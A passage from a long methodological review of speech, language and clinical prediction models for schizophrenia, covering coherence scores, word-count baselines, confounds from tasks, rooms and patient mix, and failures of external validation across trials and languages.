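| Speaking tasks | Memories of sadness, fear, anger and happiness | Two comic strips, instructions for a chair, a story about a present |
| Words per task, patients | 145 | 93 |
| Words per task, controls | 232 | 184 |

The Russian data also include 18 people with mainly depressive symptoms.

### Coherence in three sentences

Several of the 51 measures try to detect speech that jumps between topics. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For a text of N sentences, S₁ to S_N, first-order coherence is usually the average similarity between neighbours:

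coherence = [cos(S₁, S₂) + cos(S₂, S₃) + … + cos(S_N−1, S_N)] / (N − 1)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let one stand for dogs and the other for buses:

- "My dog is old" gets (1, 0).
- "He sleeps when we take the bus" gets (0.8, 0.6).
- "The bus was late again" gets (0, 1).

In this order, the neighbouring sentences have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, so coherence is 0.7. If the speaker mentions the late bus before the sleeping dog, the similarities are 0 and 0.6, and coherence falls to 0.3, even though the three sentences are the same.

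The score depends on choices unrelated to the patient, such as the language model used to compute it. Stein and colleagues tried word2vec, GloVe and BERT, and only the word2vec versions did better than simple counts, and only in German. All three models date from 2019 or earlier, so the comparison can't show how well a current model would do.

The length of the speech also matters, especially for teams that use the lowest similarity instead of the average, as Bedi and colleagues did. If the similarity of each pair of consecutive sentences is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest value will average 0.33 for someone who says three sentences and 0.05 for someone who says 21. Patients who say little would then look more coherent than talkative controls, even if both groups connected their sentences in the same way.

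### Counting words as a baseline

Stein and colleagues used the number of words, the number of sentences, and the average sentence length as simple baselines. They asked whether the other measures correlated more strongly with the patients' PANSS totals than the best baseline did.

In German, nine measures correlated more strongly with severity than sentence length did. Five of them were three versions of coherence, the rate of particles such as "not", and the number of different words relative to all words. The other four came from word graphs, in which each word is a point and lines join words that occur near each other. The graph measures had an average correlation of −0.31 with severity, compared with −0.28 for sentence length, so they explained about 10 percent of the variation in severity and sentence length explained about 8 percent. In Russian, no measure beat the word count.

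The baselines did even better at separating patients from controls. By AUC, no measure beat the best baseline in either language.

Many of the complex measures may partly reflect word count, since the ones that performed better also tended to correlate more strongly with the baselines. For example, the team built the graphs in moving windows of 100 words to reduce the effect of length. But the average Russian patient said only 93 words per task, so many patients' whole answers would fit into one window, and the number of points in the graph would depend heavily on how much they said.

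The team calls the study exploratory. After correction for 51 comparisons, the samples were large enough to reliably detect only very large group differences, of at least 1.05 standard deviations. Based on the published averages, patients and controls differed in word count by about 0.76 standard deviations in the German sample from Berlin and 1.12 in the Russian sample from Moscow, so only the Moscow difference would have been large enough to detect reliably. With equally large groups and bell-shaped distributions, classifying people by word count alone would be about 65 percent accurate in Berlin and 71 percent in Moscow.

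Complex measures may also have been at a disadvantage because negative symptoms predominated in both samples, which favours counting words. Stein and colleagues think complex measures might do better on longer speech, in combination, or for a specific symptom such as derailment. Their samples were too small to test combinations reliably.

Counting words takes almost no effort once there is a transcript. If a team reports 80 percent accuracy from an elaborate language model, readers need to know how accurate word count alone is on the same recordings. Without that figure, they can't tell whether the model detects disorganised thinking or short answers.

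### What people talk about, and for how long

Each participant did four tasks, so Stein and colleagues could also check whether the choice of task changes which measures correlate well with the PANSS total. They calculated how well these correlations agreed across the four tasks, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.58 for German and 0.37 for Russian.

The German tasks were four parts of the same interview, each about a different emotion, and even these gave different results. The Russian tasks had less in common, which may be why their results agreed less, although correlations from only 31 patients are also noisier. The measures that did best on average varied least between tasks.

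The German participants had to talk about emotional memories, while the Russian tasks were more neutral, so the team can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the language or the task.

*An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks*, a Japanese study of 104 patients, compared three tasks within one language. Patients used fewer adverbs than controls in free conversation, storytelling and picture description, but the difference was greatest in free conversation. Simpler sentence structure stood out only in storytelling, possibly because people in free conversation can avoid difficult sentences. In picture description, patients used shorter sentences. People could be classified about equally well from any of the three tasks, so teams that used different tasks could report similar accuracies and still disagree about which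 features of speech are abnormal.

One of the strongest Japanese markers was a lower rate of case particles, short words that show who did what to whom. English has no direct equivalent, so a team using English data couldn't look for this marker.

He, Ortiz-García de la Foz and colleagues (2024), in *Task-voting for schizophrenia spectrum disorders prediction using machine learning*, trained one classifier on each of five Spanish recordings per person and combined their predictions by vote. Accuracy was 84 percent on held-out people. It fell most when the team removed the picture descriptions and least when they removed free speech, which seems to contradict the Japanese emphasis on conversation. But this ranking of tasks is weak evidence, because the held-out group was a tenth of 92 people, or about nine, and the team had also used accuracy on that group to decide how many features to keep.

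The Spanish patients used more first-person pronouns than controls. One earlier study had found fewer, and another had found more. The team suggests that the results may differ because of the task, since people are more likely to say "I" when asked about their lives than when shown a picture. Spanish also marks person on the verb, so a program that counts only pronouns misses many references to the speaker.

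People at clinical high risk also differ from controls in some ways that are stable across tasks and in others that depend on the task. Bilgrami, Broome and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from the AMP-SCZ project in *Collecting language, speech acoustics, and facial expression to predict psychosis*. High-risk speakers used fewer adjectives, adverbs and nouns than controls across the three tasks, but used more complex embedded clauses in only two of them.

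Teams also decide how long people should speak. In *Tracking the dynamic breakdown of contextual coherence in schizophrenia using language models*, participants had a target of one minute for each of eight tasks. If someone stopped early, the examiner asked for more and paused the recording during the prompt. This gives everyone a similar length of speech but hides part of a symptom, because a person with poverty of speech would have stopped sooner without the prompt. A word count from these recordings mostly measures how fast people talk.

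*Real-time geometric complexity of language is associated with global functioning* uses four three-minute picture descriptions rather than eight one-minute ones, because its measures track how meaning shifts from one utterance to the next, and estimating this reliably requires long, unbroken stretches of speech. The same total time split into eight pieces might have given less stable results.

### Which patients

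A measure can only track symptoms that the patients in the dataset have. In the German sample, the average score on the PANSS positive subscale was 12.7 (the minimum is 7), and the measures correlated more weakly with positive than with overall symptoms. In the Russian sample, with an average of 15.9, several graph measures did better than the best baseline for positive symptoms, but none did for the total score. Two teams, each with only one of these datasets, could have reached opposite conclusions about graph measures.

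In *Turn-taking fluency in free conversations with individuals diagnosed with schizophrenia*, patients with higher depression ratings left longer gaps and pauses, with correlations of about 0.6. Pause measures may therefore look better at detecting schizophrenia in a study with more depressed patients.

The same researchers found no link between medication and turn-taking, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The smallest correlation they list as significant is 0.59, which suggests that their sample was small and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

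Comparing doses among patients also can't show whether a model detects treatment, which most patients receive and controls don't. Bhullar and colleagues reduced this problem by recording most of their first-episode patients after less than three days of treatment. They also recorded patients with established schizophrenia who receive long-acting injections. A classifier might well score differently on the two groups, but the established patients have also been ill for longer, so the difference could not be attributed to the drugs alone.

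*Neuroimaging in schizophrenia*, a review, notes that years of antipsychotic treatment affect grey matter volume and the connections between brain regions, and that brain-scan studies rarely account for this fully. A dataset of long-treated patients may therefore be easier to classify than one of patients at the start of their illness.

### Which controls

Most studies compare patients with healthy people, so a high score may reflect signs of illness in general. Stein and colleagues tested this with the Russian speakers who had mainly depressive symptoms. They calculated how clearly each measure separated controls from patients with psychosis and, separately, from the depressed group. Across the measures, the two sets of results correlated at 0.85.

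People with psychosis said 93 words per task, depressed people 96, and controls 184. A classifier based on word count would separate either group from the controls about equally well, but it could hardly distinguish psychosis from depression. Particles were an exception, since people with psychosis used more of them than controls did and depressed people used slightly fewer.

The figure of 0.85 probably overstates the overlap, because both comparisons use the same 30 controls. If those controls were unusually talkative, both gaps would widen. With groups of these sizes, the shared controls would produce a correlation of about 0.44 even if neither illness affected speech. The depressed group was also unusual in that all 18 were women, and they averaged 21 years of age and 12.7 years of education, compared with 15.4 years of education for the controls.

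Harder comparisons usually give lower scores. *Towards a scalable approach to assess speech organization across the psychosis-spectrum* cites accuracies of 70 to 93 percent for distinguishing healthy people from those with a schizophrenia spectrum or bipolar disorder. Spencer and colleagues reached only 50 to 57 percent when sorting people into healthy, high-risk and first-episode groups. Part of the drop is expected because chance accuracy is 33 percent for three equal groups, compared with 50 percent for two.

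Healthy controls may still differ from patients in background. The Russian controls had about two more years of education than the patients with psychosis. Education also differed in the Japanese study, but the researchers had this information for only 51 patients and 70 controls. When they repeated the analysis on those people, adjusting for education, the three main speech markers remained significant.

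Brain-scan studies can be unbalanced too. Ishida, Tanigaki and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based morphological brain analysis in schizophrenia and unaffected siblings*, pooled five public databases with 475 patients and 488 controls. Women made up 25 percent of the patients and 40 percent of the controls, and the team describes adjusting for age and head size but not sex. The proportion of patients varied from 43 to 71 percent across the databases. Someone who knew only each person's sex and database could classify 58 percent of them correctly, while always answering "control" would be correct for 51 percent.

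This imbalance can't explain the team's reported AUC of 0.9986, which is far above the results of other large studies. A more likely cause is that the team calculated the final score by averaging five models, each trained without one of the databases. For any given person, four of the five models were therefore trained on data from that person's database, probably often including that person's scan. If the AUC comes from these averages, it mostly measures performance on the training data.

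### Rooms and scanners

Jelić, Jambrošić and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Features of Sustained Phonation for Schizophrenia Classification*, tried to recognise schizophrenia from half a second of the vowel "ah". They used the same laptop and microphone for all 84 participants, but recorded all 41 patients in one room at a clinic and the 43 controls at seven other places. This is a more extreme version of the problem in the Slovene study.

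Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.873, which fell to 0.806 when they adjusted the voice features for loudness, low-frequency energy and a constant offset in the signal. The recording conditions therefore seem to have contributed to the score, although the drop of 0.067 is smaller than the variation between rounds of cross-validation. The adjustment may also have removed some real differences between the voices, since patients may speak more softly.

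The team had cleaned the recordings and kept only the steadiest half-second of each. On the original, full-length recordings, the finished model had an AUC of 0.639 (confidence interval 0.514 to 0.763). Both the cleaning and the length had changed, so the team can't say which one caused the drop. In the raw recordings, the model's most important feature, the asymmetry of the sound wave, correlated with diagnosis at −0.35. That correlation shrank to −0.04 after the team accounted for loudness and low-frequency energy.

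Jelić and colleagues acknowledge that no analysis of these data can fully separate the effects of the illness from those of the room, because they recorded no controls in the patients' room. Recording even a few there would have allowed a direct comparison.

Training a classifier only on the silent parts of recordings is a quick way to check whether it could be relying on recording conditions. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, ran this test on five widely used collections of recordings from people with depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering or slurred speech. Classifiers trained on silence alone often did as well as or better than those trained on the full recordings. Earlier researchers had reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on the silent parts of an Alzheimer's dataset. None of these collections covers schizophrenia, but any team that has recorded patients and controls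 in different places could run the same test.

In brain imaging, differences between scanners can affect a classifier's results. *A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling* reports that, on a large autism dataset, a classifier given only the site where each person was scanned predicted the diagnosis with 65 percent accuracy. Software that evens out differences between scanners helps, but according to the review of schizophrenia imaging it doesn't remove them completely.

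*Towards collaborative data science in mental health research* used a more careful design, matching each of 498 patients with schizophrenia from three sites to a healthy person of the same sex and similar age. The researchers estimated each site's average from its healthy participants only, so that correcting for site differences wouldn't erase effects of the illness. This works only if every site has scanned healthy people, and the vowel study didn't have healthy participants from every site.

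### How many of the people are ill

The proportion of patients in the sample can change a score even if the model and the participants' speech stay exactly the same. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 percent. A team tests it on 1,000 people:

| Patients among the 1,000 | Patients it flags | Others it flags | Flagged people who are patients | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 0.80 |
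| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 0.07 |

For any proportion of patients p, the share of positive results that are right is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The accuracy is 80 percent in all three rows, but always answering "control" would score 50, 80 and 99 percent.

The two datasets that Stein and colleagues used have different proportions of patients. If a model had 80 percent sensitivity and specificity in both, a positive result would be correct 92 percent of the time in the German sample, where three quarters of the people are patients, and 81 percent of the time in the Russian sample of patients and healthy controls. Its F1 scores would be 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. A reader who saw only these scores might conclude that the model works better in German.

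Accuracy also changes with the proportion of patients whenever sensitivity and specificity differ. The Slovene model has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.87, so its accuracy would be 79 percent if three quarters of the sample were patients and 85 percent if a fifth were. AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of patients, so it is easier to compare between studies.

In a real clinic, sensitivity and specificity would probably change as well. Unlike healthy volunteers, many of the people there without schizophrenia have depression or another illness that also makes people say less. If specificity fell from 80 to 60 percent in a clinic where one person in five has schizophrenia, only a third of the positive results would be right.

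## Do models work on patients from another study?

The direct way to find out how much a result depends on its dataset is to test the finished model on people from another study, which is called external validation. Few teams do this. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies that linked voice or speech to mental health, and only two of them (3 percent) tested their findings on an independent dataset.

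Of the 68 studies, 56 (82 percent) were about depression, and the search terms included neither schizophrenia nor psychosis. Some of the 68 looked only for associations and did not build a predictive model, so the share of predictive models that were externally validated is probably higher than 3 percent.

Schizophrenia research has the same gap. All 14 symptom-scoring studies found by He and colleagues used a single language. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) cites eight earlier studies that used clinical and background data to predict how a psychotic illness would change. Only two of them had succeeded on outside data.

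### Five drug trials

In the best-known external test, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues asked whether information collected before treatment could predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission four weeks later. They obtained five trials of antipsychotic drugs from YODA, Yale University's archive of clinical trials. The drug company Janssen funded all five, which enrolled 1,962 patients at 194 sites on four continents between 2004 and 2009. One trial was for adults in a first episode, two for adults with chronic illness, one for older adults and one for teenagers. The analysis covered the 1,513 patients with PANSS ratings both at the start and after four weeks.

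Patients were again considered in remission if they scored no higher than mild on core PANSS items. Remission was least common among the older adults (24 percent) and most common in the first-episode trial (47 percent). The team repeated the analysis with three other outcomes, which were a 25 percent fall in the PANSS total, a 50 percent fall, and the percentage change.

Each patient had 217 predictors, covering background, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, movement side effects, blood and urine tests, and whether the patient got a drug or a placebo. Some combined the treatment with another predictor, in case a trait matters only for people who get the drug.

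The model was an elastic net, a form of regression that gives each predictor a weight and adds up the weighted values to estimate the chance of remission. Training looks for the weights b that minimise

prediction error + λ × [α × Σ|b| + (1 − α) × Σb² / 2]

The part in brackets is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The absolute values push the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero, while the squares shrink all the weights a little. α sets the balance between the two. The team tried 400 combinations of λ and α and kept the one that did best in ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times.

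Of the patients, 34 percent reached remission, so a model that always predicted "no remission" would have been 66 percent accurate. The team therefore reported balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for any model that makes the same prediction for every patient.

| Who the model was tested on | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients it was trained on | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
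| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from one of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, a balanced accuracy of 0.72 means that 57 percent of the patients predicted to reach remission would do so. At 0.54, the figure is 38 percent, barely above the 34 percent for all patients. Pooling trials gave the model several times as many training patients as most single trials offered, but did not improve average balanced accuracy.

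More than half of the loss appeared before the models were tested on another trial. The 0.72 was measured on the models' own training data, so the fair starting point is the 0.60 from cross-validation. From there, the score fell by about 0.06 when the models were tested on another trial. Even the 0.60 is probably a little high, because the team chose the models' settings in the same cross-validation rounds that produced the score.

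Chekroud and colleagues describe the models as no better than chance outside their own trial, and in 20 of the 25 external tests the models did not do significantly better than chance. But some of the tests were weak. Only 24 of the 99 older adults reached remission, so random guessing could score anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61. The average over all 20 pairs of trials is more informative. If the models had no predictive ability, it should fall within about 0.03 of 0.50, even if the four models tested on each trial all made the same mistakes. The actual average was 0.54, which suggests a real signal that is too weak to be useful. Psychiatric News' *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* reported that the program "failed to break 50%" on other trials, which isn't what the paper found.

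The same pattern appeared with all four outcomes and with random forests, which can detect more complicated relationships than an elastic net. An early version of the analysis, in Chekroud's *Why Validation Matters* (2018), used 125 predictors to predict the 25 percent fall in PANSS. Balanced accuracy ranged from 75 to 100 percent on the training data, but averaged between 50.5 and 54.2 percent when a model trained on one trial was applied to the others.

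### Why the drug models failed

One of three explanations Chekroud and colleagues offer is that patients may differ too much between trials, since "schizophrenia" covers both a teenager in a first episode and a 70-year-old who has been ill for decades. The three pairs of trials in which a model beat chance were all among the three adult trials, which fits this idea. But those results didn't hold consistently with the other outcomes, and the models transferred poorly even between the most similar trials.

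The trials may also have collected the wrong information, or too little of it. They recorded nothing about patients' social circumstances, which have predicted outcomes in first-episode psychosis. Researchers disagree about what to add. Joseph Kambeitz, a co-author, suggests biological samples, language and smartphone use, according to the University of Cologne's *Clinical predictive models created by AI are accurate but study-specific*. Chekroud told Psychiatric News that he doubts anyone can collect genetic and imaging data from enough patients. In the same article, Joshua Gordon, then the outgoing NIMH director, suggested inexpensive computer tasks that measure how well a person perceives things or responds to rewards.

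Outcomes may also depend on the trial itself, for example on how it recruited patients or adjusted doses. Everyone in a trial shares these conditions, so a model trained on that trial can't learn their effect. Ordinary clinics vary much more than trials run by large companies, which follow detailed protocols. If this explanation is right, the models would do even worse in routine care.

The main reply is that the failure came from the analysis. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, a preprint of their remission study, attribute it to the peaking phenomenon, in which predictions get worse once a model has too many predictors for its data. With fewer predictors and more patients, their models reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.64, and 0.67 on 1,463 patients from trials that compared one active drug with another.

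This reply explains a good part of the failure, because the random columns in that study lowered balanced accuracy almost exactly to the level that Chekroud and colleagues had found between trials. Excess predictors are therefore enough to cause such a failure, though this doesn't prove that they caused this one. All the new trials also came from the same sponsor and archive as the old ones, so the models have not been tested on data that another organisation collected. Hieronymus and colleagues conclude that the achievable accuracy will remain unknown until researchers analyse more data.

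Chekroud and colleagues also suggest a less ambitious goal, in which a large health system trains a model on its own patients and tests it on people who arrive later. Such a model might fail elsewhere, but the clinics that built it could still use it. Kambeitz, by contrast, says a model should predict equally well in a hospital in the United States, Germany or Chile.

### Two trials on different continents

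Coutts and colleagues tested models across two trials whose patients differed more, and got better results. CATIE was an American trial in people with established schizophrenia, whose average age was 41. EUFEST was a European trial in people with a first episode, whose average age was 26. The team trained models on 594 CATIE patients and 323 EUFEST patients, using 91 predictors recorded in both trials, and then tested each model on patients from the other trial. The models predicted outcomes similar to those in the Janssen trials, but measured after three months.

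| Balanced accuracy for remission | Own trial, cross-validated | Other trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on CATIE | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Model trained on EUFEST | 62.4% | 65.7% |

Both fixed models beat chance on patients from the other continent. The CATIE model also reached 72.6 percent on 83 patients from seven CATIE sites that the team had held back. That group is small, with about 25 patients in remission, so the gap between 72.6 and 63.5 percent could be due to chance.

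How well the models worked depended heavily on which outcome they predicted. Models that predicted a 25 percent fall in symptoms did poorly within each trial and failed on the other trial, and models that predicted the percentage change were weak in every test (correlations between 0.14 and 0.23). The final PANSS total was much easier to predict, partly because people who start out very ill tend to remain more ill than others. In the CATIE model, the correlation between predicted and actual totals was higher among patients whose symptoms had hardly changed.

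Remission has a similar weakness, because patients who start with mild symptoms reach it more easily. When Coutts and colleagues divided the patients into quarters by starting severity, the CATIE model's balanced accuracy within the quarters was between 50 and 62 percent, compared with 69 percent overall. Much of its success therefore came from separating mildly ill patients from severely ill ones, which a clinician can do without a model. It still did better than chance in the two middle quarters, where starting severity is least useful for predicting remission.

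In the two studies with positive results, by Coutts and colleagues and by Hieronymus and colleagues, models predicting remission scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on new trials. Both studies used starting severity as a predictor, but the other predictors, the patients and the length of treatment differed. These scores may be near the limit for ordinary clinical data, or they may be similar because the models relied on the same easy signal, starting severity.

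The probabilities transferred less well than the classifications. After three months, 30.5 percent of the CATIE patients were in remission, compared with 67.8 percent of the EUFEST patients, so the CATIE model overestimated the risk that a European patient would stay ill. Coutts and colleagues think clinics may have to recalibrate such a model before use by adjusting its probabilities to fit local patients. They don't consider the models ready for clinical use.

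When the team used the same models to predict remission after 12 months instead of three, balanced accuracy fell to 66.3 percent for the CATIE model and 57.1 percent for the EUFEST model. Coutts and colleagues also cite a failed test by Slot and colleagues, who had tried to predict how well people function after a first episode. EUFEST was one of the two datasets in that test, so data from the same patients have now been used in both a successful and a failed test, with different outcomes to predict.

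### Voices in three languages

Speech models face a further obstacle when studies are done in different languages. Parola, Jessen and colleagues recorded 217 patients with schizophrenia and 221 controls who spoke Danish, German or Chinese for *Vocal markers of schizophrenia* (2024; published in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2026). They trained models on the sound of the voice and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

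F1 was about 0.75, in line with other studies, when the new people spoke the same language as the training group, but it fell substantially when they spoke a different one. The team tried to remedy this by training a single model on several languages and by using a mixture of experts, which combines the predictions of several specialised models. Both generally gave an F1 of about 0.50, roughly what a coin toss would give in a sample with almost equal numbers of patients and controls.

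The same-language result makes it unlikely that the models had learned only noise. It doesn't show that they had learned something about schizophrenia in general, because hospitals, recording equipment and recruitment also differed between languages. In addition, Chinese uses pitch to distinguish words, so a pitch measure that separates Danish patients from controls may mean something else in Chinese speech.

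He and colleagues reported smaller problems with language in their ten-centre corpus, where errors for less-studied languages such as Czech were similar to those for the other languages. But they split the participants within each language, so every language in the test set was also in the training set. The results show that one model can work for several languages it was trained on, but the study did not test whether it can handle a new one.

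Their only test on another study used the five patients in Spain, and they added it after building the models. They called the results surprisingly good for every symptom except hallucinations. But the moderate error for delusions, about 1.6 points, can mislead because it comes mostly from guessing near the middle of the scale. At the first visit, clinicians rated the five patients' delusions 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1, while the model's estimates were all between 2.6 and 3.1. The highest estimate was for the one patient without delusions.

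### Who will develop psychosis?

An early success came from research on people at clinical high risk of psychosis. Bedi and colleagues had reported perfect accuracy in 34 such people, and three years later several of the same researchers used a second cohort in *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis* (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018). The conference abstract *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth* (2018) reports that Bearden and colleagues had already analysed the second cohort's transcripts by hand and found that illogical thinking, unclear references and speech with little content predicted later psychosis.

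The new classifier used three signs: low coherence between phrases, coherence that varied more, and fewer possessive pronouns such as "my" or "their". The team built it on the second cohort, where it was 83 percent accurate. It was 79 percent accurate on the original cohort.

This was an external test on people interviewed under a different protocol, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 83 to 79 percent. But 79 percent of 34 people is 27, and predicting that nobody would develop psychosis would have been right for 29. Accuracy also doesn't show which people the model got wrong. Balanced accuracy would be 0.88 if the 27 correct predictions included all five people who became ill, and 0.47 if they included none of them.

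Corcoran and colleagues built a new model on the second cohort and tested it on the first. The first cohort had already shown that coherence was worth measuring, so it influenced the design of the model it was later used to test. The general finding that less coherent speech precedes psychosis carried over, but the 2015 classifier itself was not tested on new patients.

Few other studies have tried to predict who will develop psychosis. Zhang, Carrió and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, found 15 studies that used automated language analysis on people at risk. Three tested whether language predicted the onset of psychosis and reported accuracies of 79, 90 and 100 percent. Two of these, by Bedi and colleagues and Corcoran and colleagues, share a cohort.

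The evidence on coherence is mixed even for the easier task of comparing people at risk with healthy controls. Three of the 15 studies found lower coherence in the at-risk group, one found higher coherence, and another found that most people at risk spoke about as coherently as the controls. A fixed model that treats low coherence as a warning sign would probably fail on the groups in the last two studies.

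Researchers have tested other kinds of risk model on patients from outside the original study. *Toward Generalizable and Transdiagnostic Tools for Psychosis Prediction* (Koutsouleris, Worthington and colleagues, 2021) validated a published risk calculator from NAPLS-2, a North American project, in PRONIA, a separate project with several sites, and then tried to improve it. Speech researchers could do the same, with one team publishing a complete model and others testing it unchanged before they modify it.

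### Similar associations in Dutch and American speech

Ciampelli and colleagues published a larger speech study in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study finds associations between particular speech patterns and particular schizophrenia symptoms* (2026) describes the two cohorts, which the team analysed separately.

| | Dutch cohort | US cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 356 | 72 |
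| Speech samples | 773 | 165 |
| Diagnoses | Schizophrenia spectrum disorders | These and bipolar I disorder |
| Recorded by | Trained researchers | An app on a tablet |
| Symptom scale | PANSS | BPRS |
| Speech components | 11 | 8 |

Each component combines related measures, such as loudness or sentence length. In the Dutch cohort, people with blunted affect spoke more quietly and in shorter sentences, and emotional withdrawal also went with shorter sentences. In the American cohort, withdrawal went with quieter speech and lower formants, the natural resonances of the voice. More withdrawn people spoke in a reduced way in both cohorts, but the measures that showed this differed.

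The team replicated a general association. They did not apply a Dutch model with fixed weights to the Americans, which would have been difficult because the components and rating scales differed. A doctor in New York who used the Dutch formula might get poor estimates even though both sets of associations are real. The Dutch associations are better supported because the researchers recorded people up to six times.

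The two successful 2026 studies also overlap. He and colleagues took their Dutch recordings from Utrecht and Groningen and their American ones from Zucker Hillside Hospital in New York. Ciampelli, a co-author of that study, recruited patients for the other at the same three centres. Some patients may be in both, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In a commentary on the study, Hamilton Morrin and Matthew Nour propose comparing each patient's speech with that patient's own usual pattern, so that accent, sex and microphone matter less. Patients would do short speech tasks every week, and a clinician would check in if the recordings moved away from that pattern. The software would still have to distinguish a relapse from a bad cold or a new phone, and Morrin and Nour want prospective trials that measure whether patients benefit.

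### Telling the causes of failure apart

A model can fail on a second study because its first result was noise, because the patients differ, or because the two teams measured the outcome differently. If the result was noise, the team needs more data or fewer predictors. If the patients differ, the team may need a separate model for each group. If the teams measured the outcome differently, they need common ratings, and the model itself may be fine. A few extra tests can help identify the cause.

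| Test | First result was noise | Patients differ | Outcome measured differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the fixed model on new patients from the first study | Fails | Works | Works |
| Run it on patients in the second study who resemble those in the first | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Run it again after one team has rated patients from both studies | Fails | Fails | Works |

The Janssen trials give the clearest evidence that noise causes the loss of accuracy, since most of the loss appeared on held-out patients from the same trial. Parola and colleagues' same-language result is evidence against this.

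A model's score on a second study can also be imprecise because that study is small. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 65 percent, and a team tests it on 30 patients, the median for speech datasets, and 30 controls. The margin of error on its balanced accuracy is about 12 percentage points either way, so the model could score 53 percent, close to chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 175 patients and 175 controls. Few speech datasets are large enough to test another team's model well, even if their owners share them.

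Differences between patients can't fully explain why models of drug outcomes often fail in new studies, because some models transfer poorly between similar groups and others transfer well between dissimilar ones. The two Janssen trials in chronic illness had very similar patients, with average starting PANSS totals of 92.4 and 92.9 and remission rates of 30 and 32 percent, yet models did not transfer well between them. The remission models of Coutts and colleagues, however, worked across patient groups that differed in age by 15 years and lived on opposite sides of an ocean.

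They may matter more for speech. Even when two groups have the same symptoms, the symptoms may affect their voices differently, and matching the groups by age or severity would not fix that. If a new model trained on the second group works well but relies on different features, the relationship between illness and speech differs between the groups. Coutts and colleagues saw a mild form of this, as unemployment helped to predict remission in the first-episode model but was not among the important predictors in the CATIE model.

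Using the same patients, Coutts and colleagues changed only the definition of treatment success, and their model no longer transferred to another trial. This is probably because 86 percent of EUFEST patients but only 37 percent of CATIE patients had a 25 percent fall in symptoms, so the same cut-off separates different kinds of people in the two trials.

Different rating scales also make it harder to use a model on patients from another study. Some centres in He and colleagues' corpus had not used the PANSS, so the team converted their scores from other scales with published formulas. In the Chinese data, the 18 patients rated on the PANSS averaged 4.61 for delusions, and the 28 with converted scores averaged 2.06. The first group may have been more ill, but the conversion may also have lowered the scores. The team could check this by having the same clinicians rate a few dozen of the original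 interviews on both scales.

Sometimes a model ranks people in a new study as well as it did in the original one, and only its cut-off is wrong. Suppose the model's scores for patients and controls follow bell curves 0.8 standard deviations apart, with the cut-off halfway between them. Balanced accuracy is then 66 percent and AUC is 0.71. If a second clinic used a microphone that raised everyone's score by two standard deviations, the model would classify 99 percent of patients as ill, but also about 95 percent of controls, and balanced accuracy would drop to 52 percent. The AUC would still be 0.71, because the order of the scores would not change, and moving the cut-off would restore balanced accuracy to 66 percent.

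A team that reports only accuracy or F1 after a failed test can't tell whether the model's scores have shifted or the model can no longer separate the groups. Reporting AUC as well takes little extra work. If AUC holds up while balanced accuracy falls, the scores have probably shifted, and a small local sample may be enough to correct them. If both fall to about 0.5, recalibration won't help.

The most useful next test of Parola and colleagues' voice models would be on a second group of Danish speakers from another hospital. If the Danish model worked on them, its failures in German and Chinese would probably be due to the change of language. If it failed, it would probably have learned something specific to the first Danish hospital, its patients or its recordings.

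## What can other researchers check when the data are private?

A team at another hospital can test a model only if its makers have released it. If they have published only a paper, outsiders can check very little. The table lists what each further release makes possible, assuming the makers have also released everything in the rows above. In practice, makers often skip a row, for example by sharing features without code.

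| What the team releases | Errors an outsider could find | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Sums that don't add up, a missing baseline, design flaws that the authors describe | Most mistakes in the data and the analysis |
| Code | Leakage and bugs in the analysis | Mistakes in work done by hand, wrong labels, poor transcripts |
| Trained model | Failure on new patients | The reason for the original score |
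| Features for each person | Scores that nobody can reproduce, results due to chance | Faults in the recording or transcription |
| De-identified transcripts | Wrong language measures, doubtful ratings of disorganised speech | Misheard words, room noise, wrong pause lengths |
| Full recordings | Poor transcription, differences between rooms | Wrong diagnoses, unreported analyses |

### Paper, code and model

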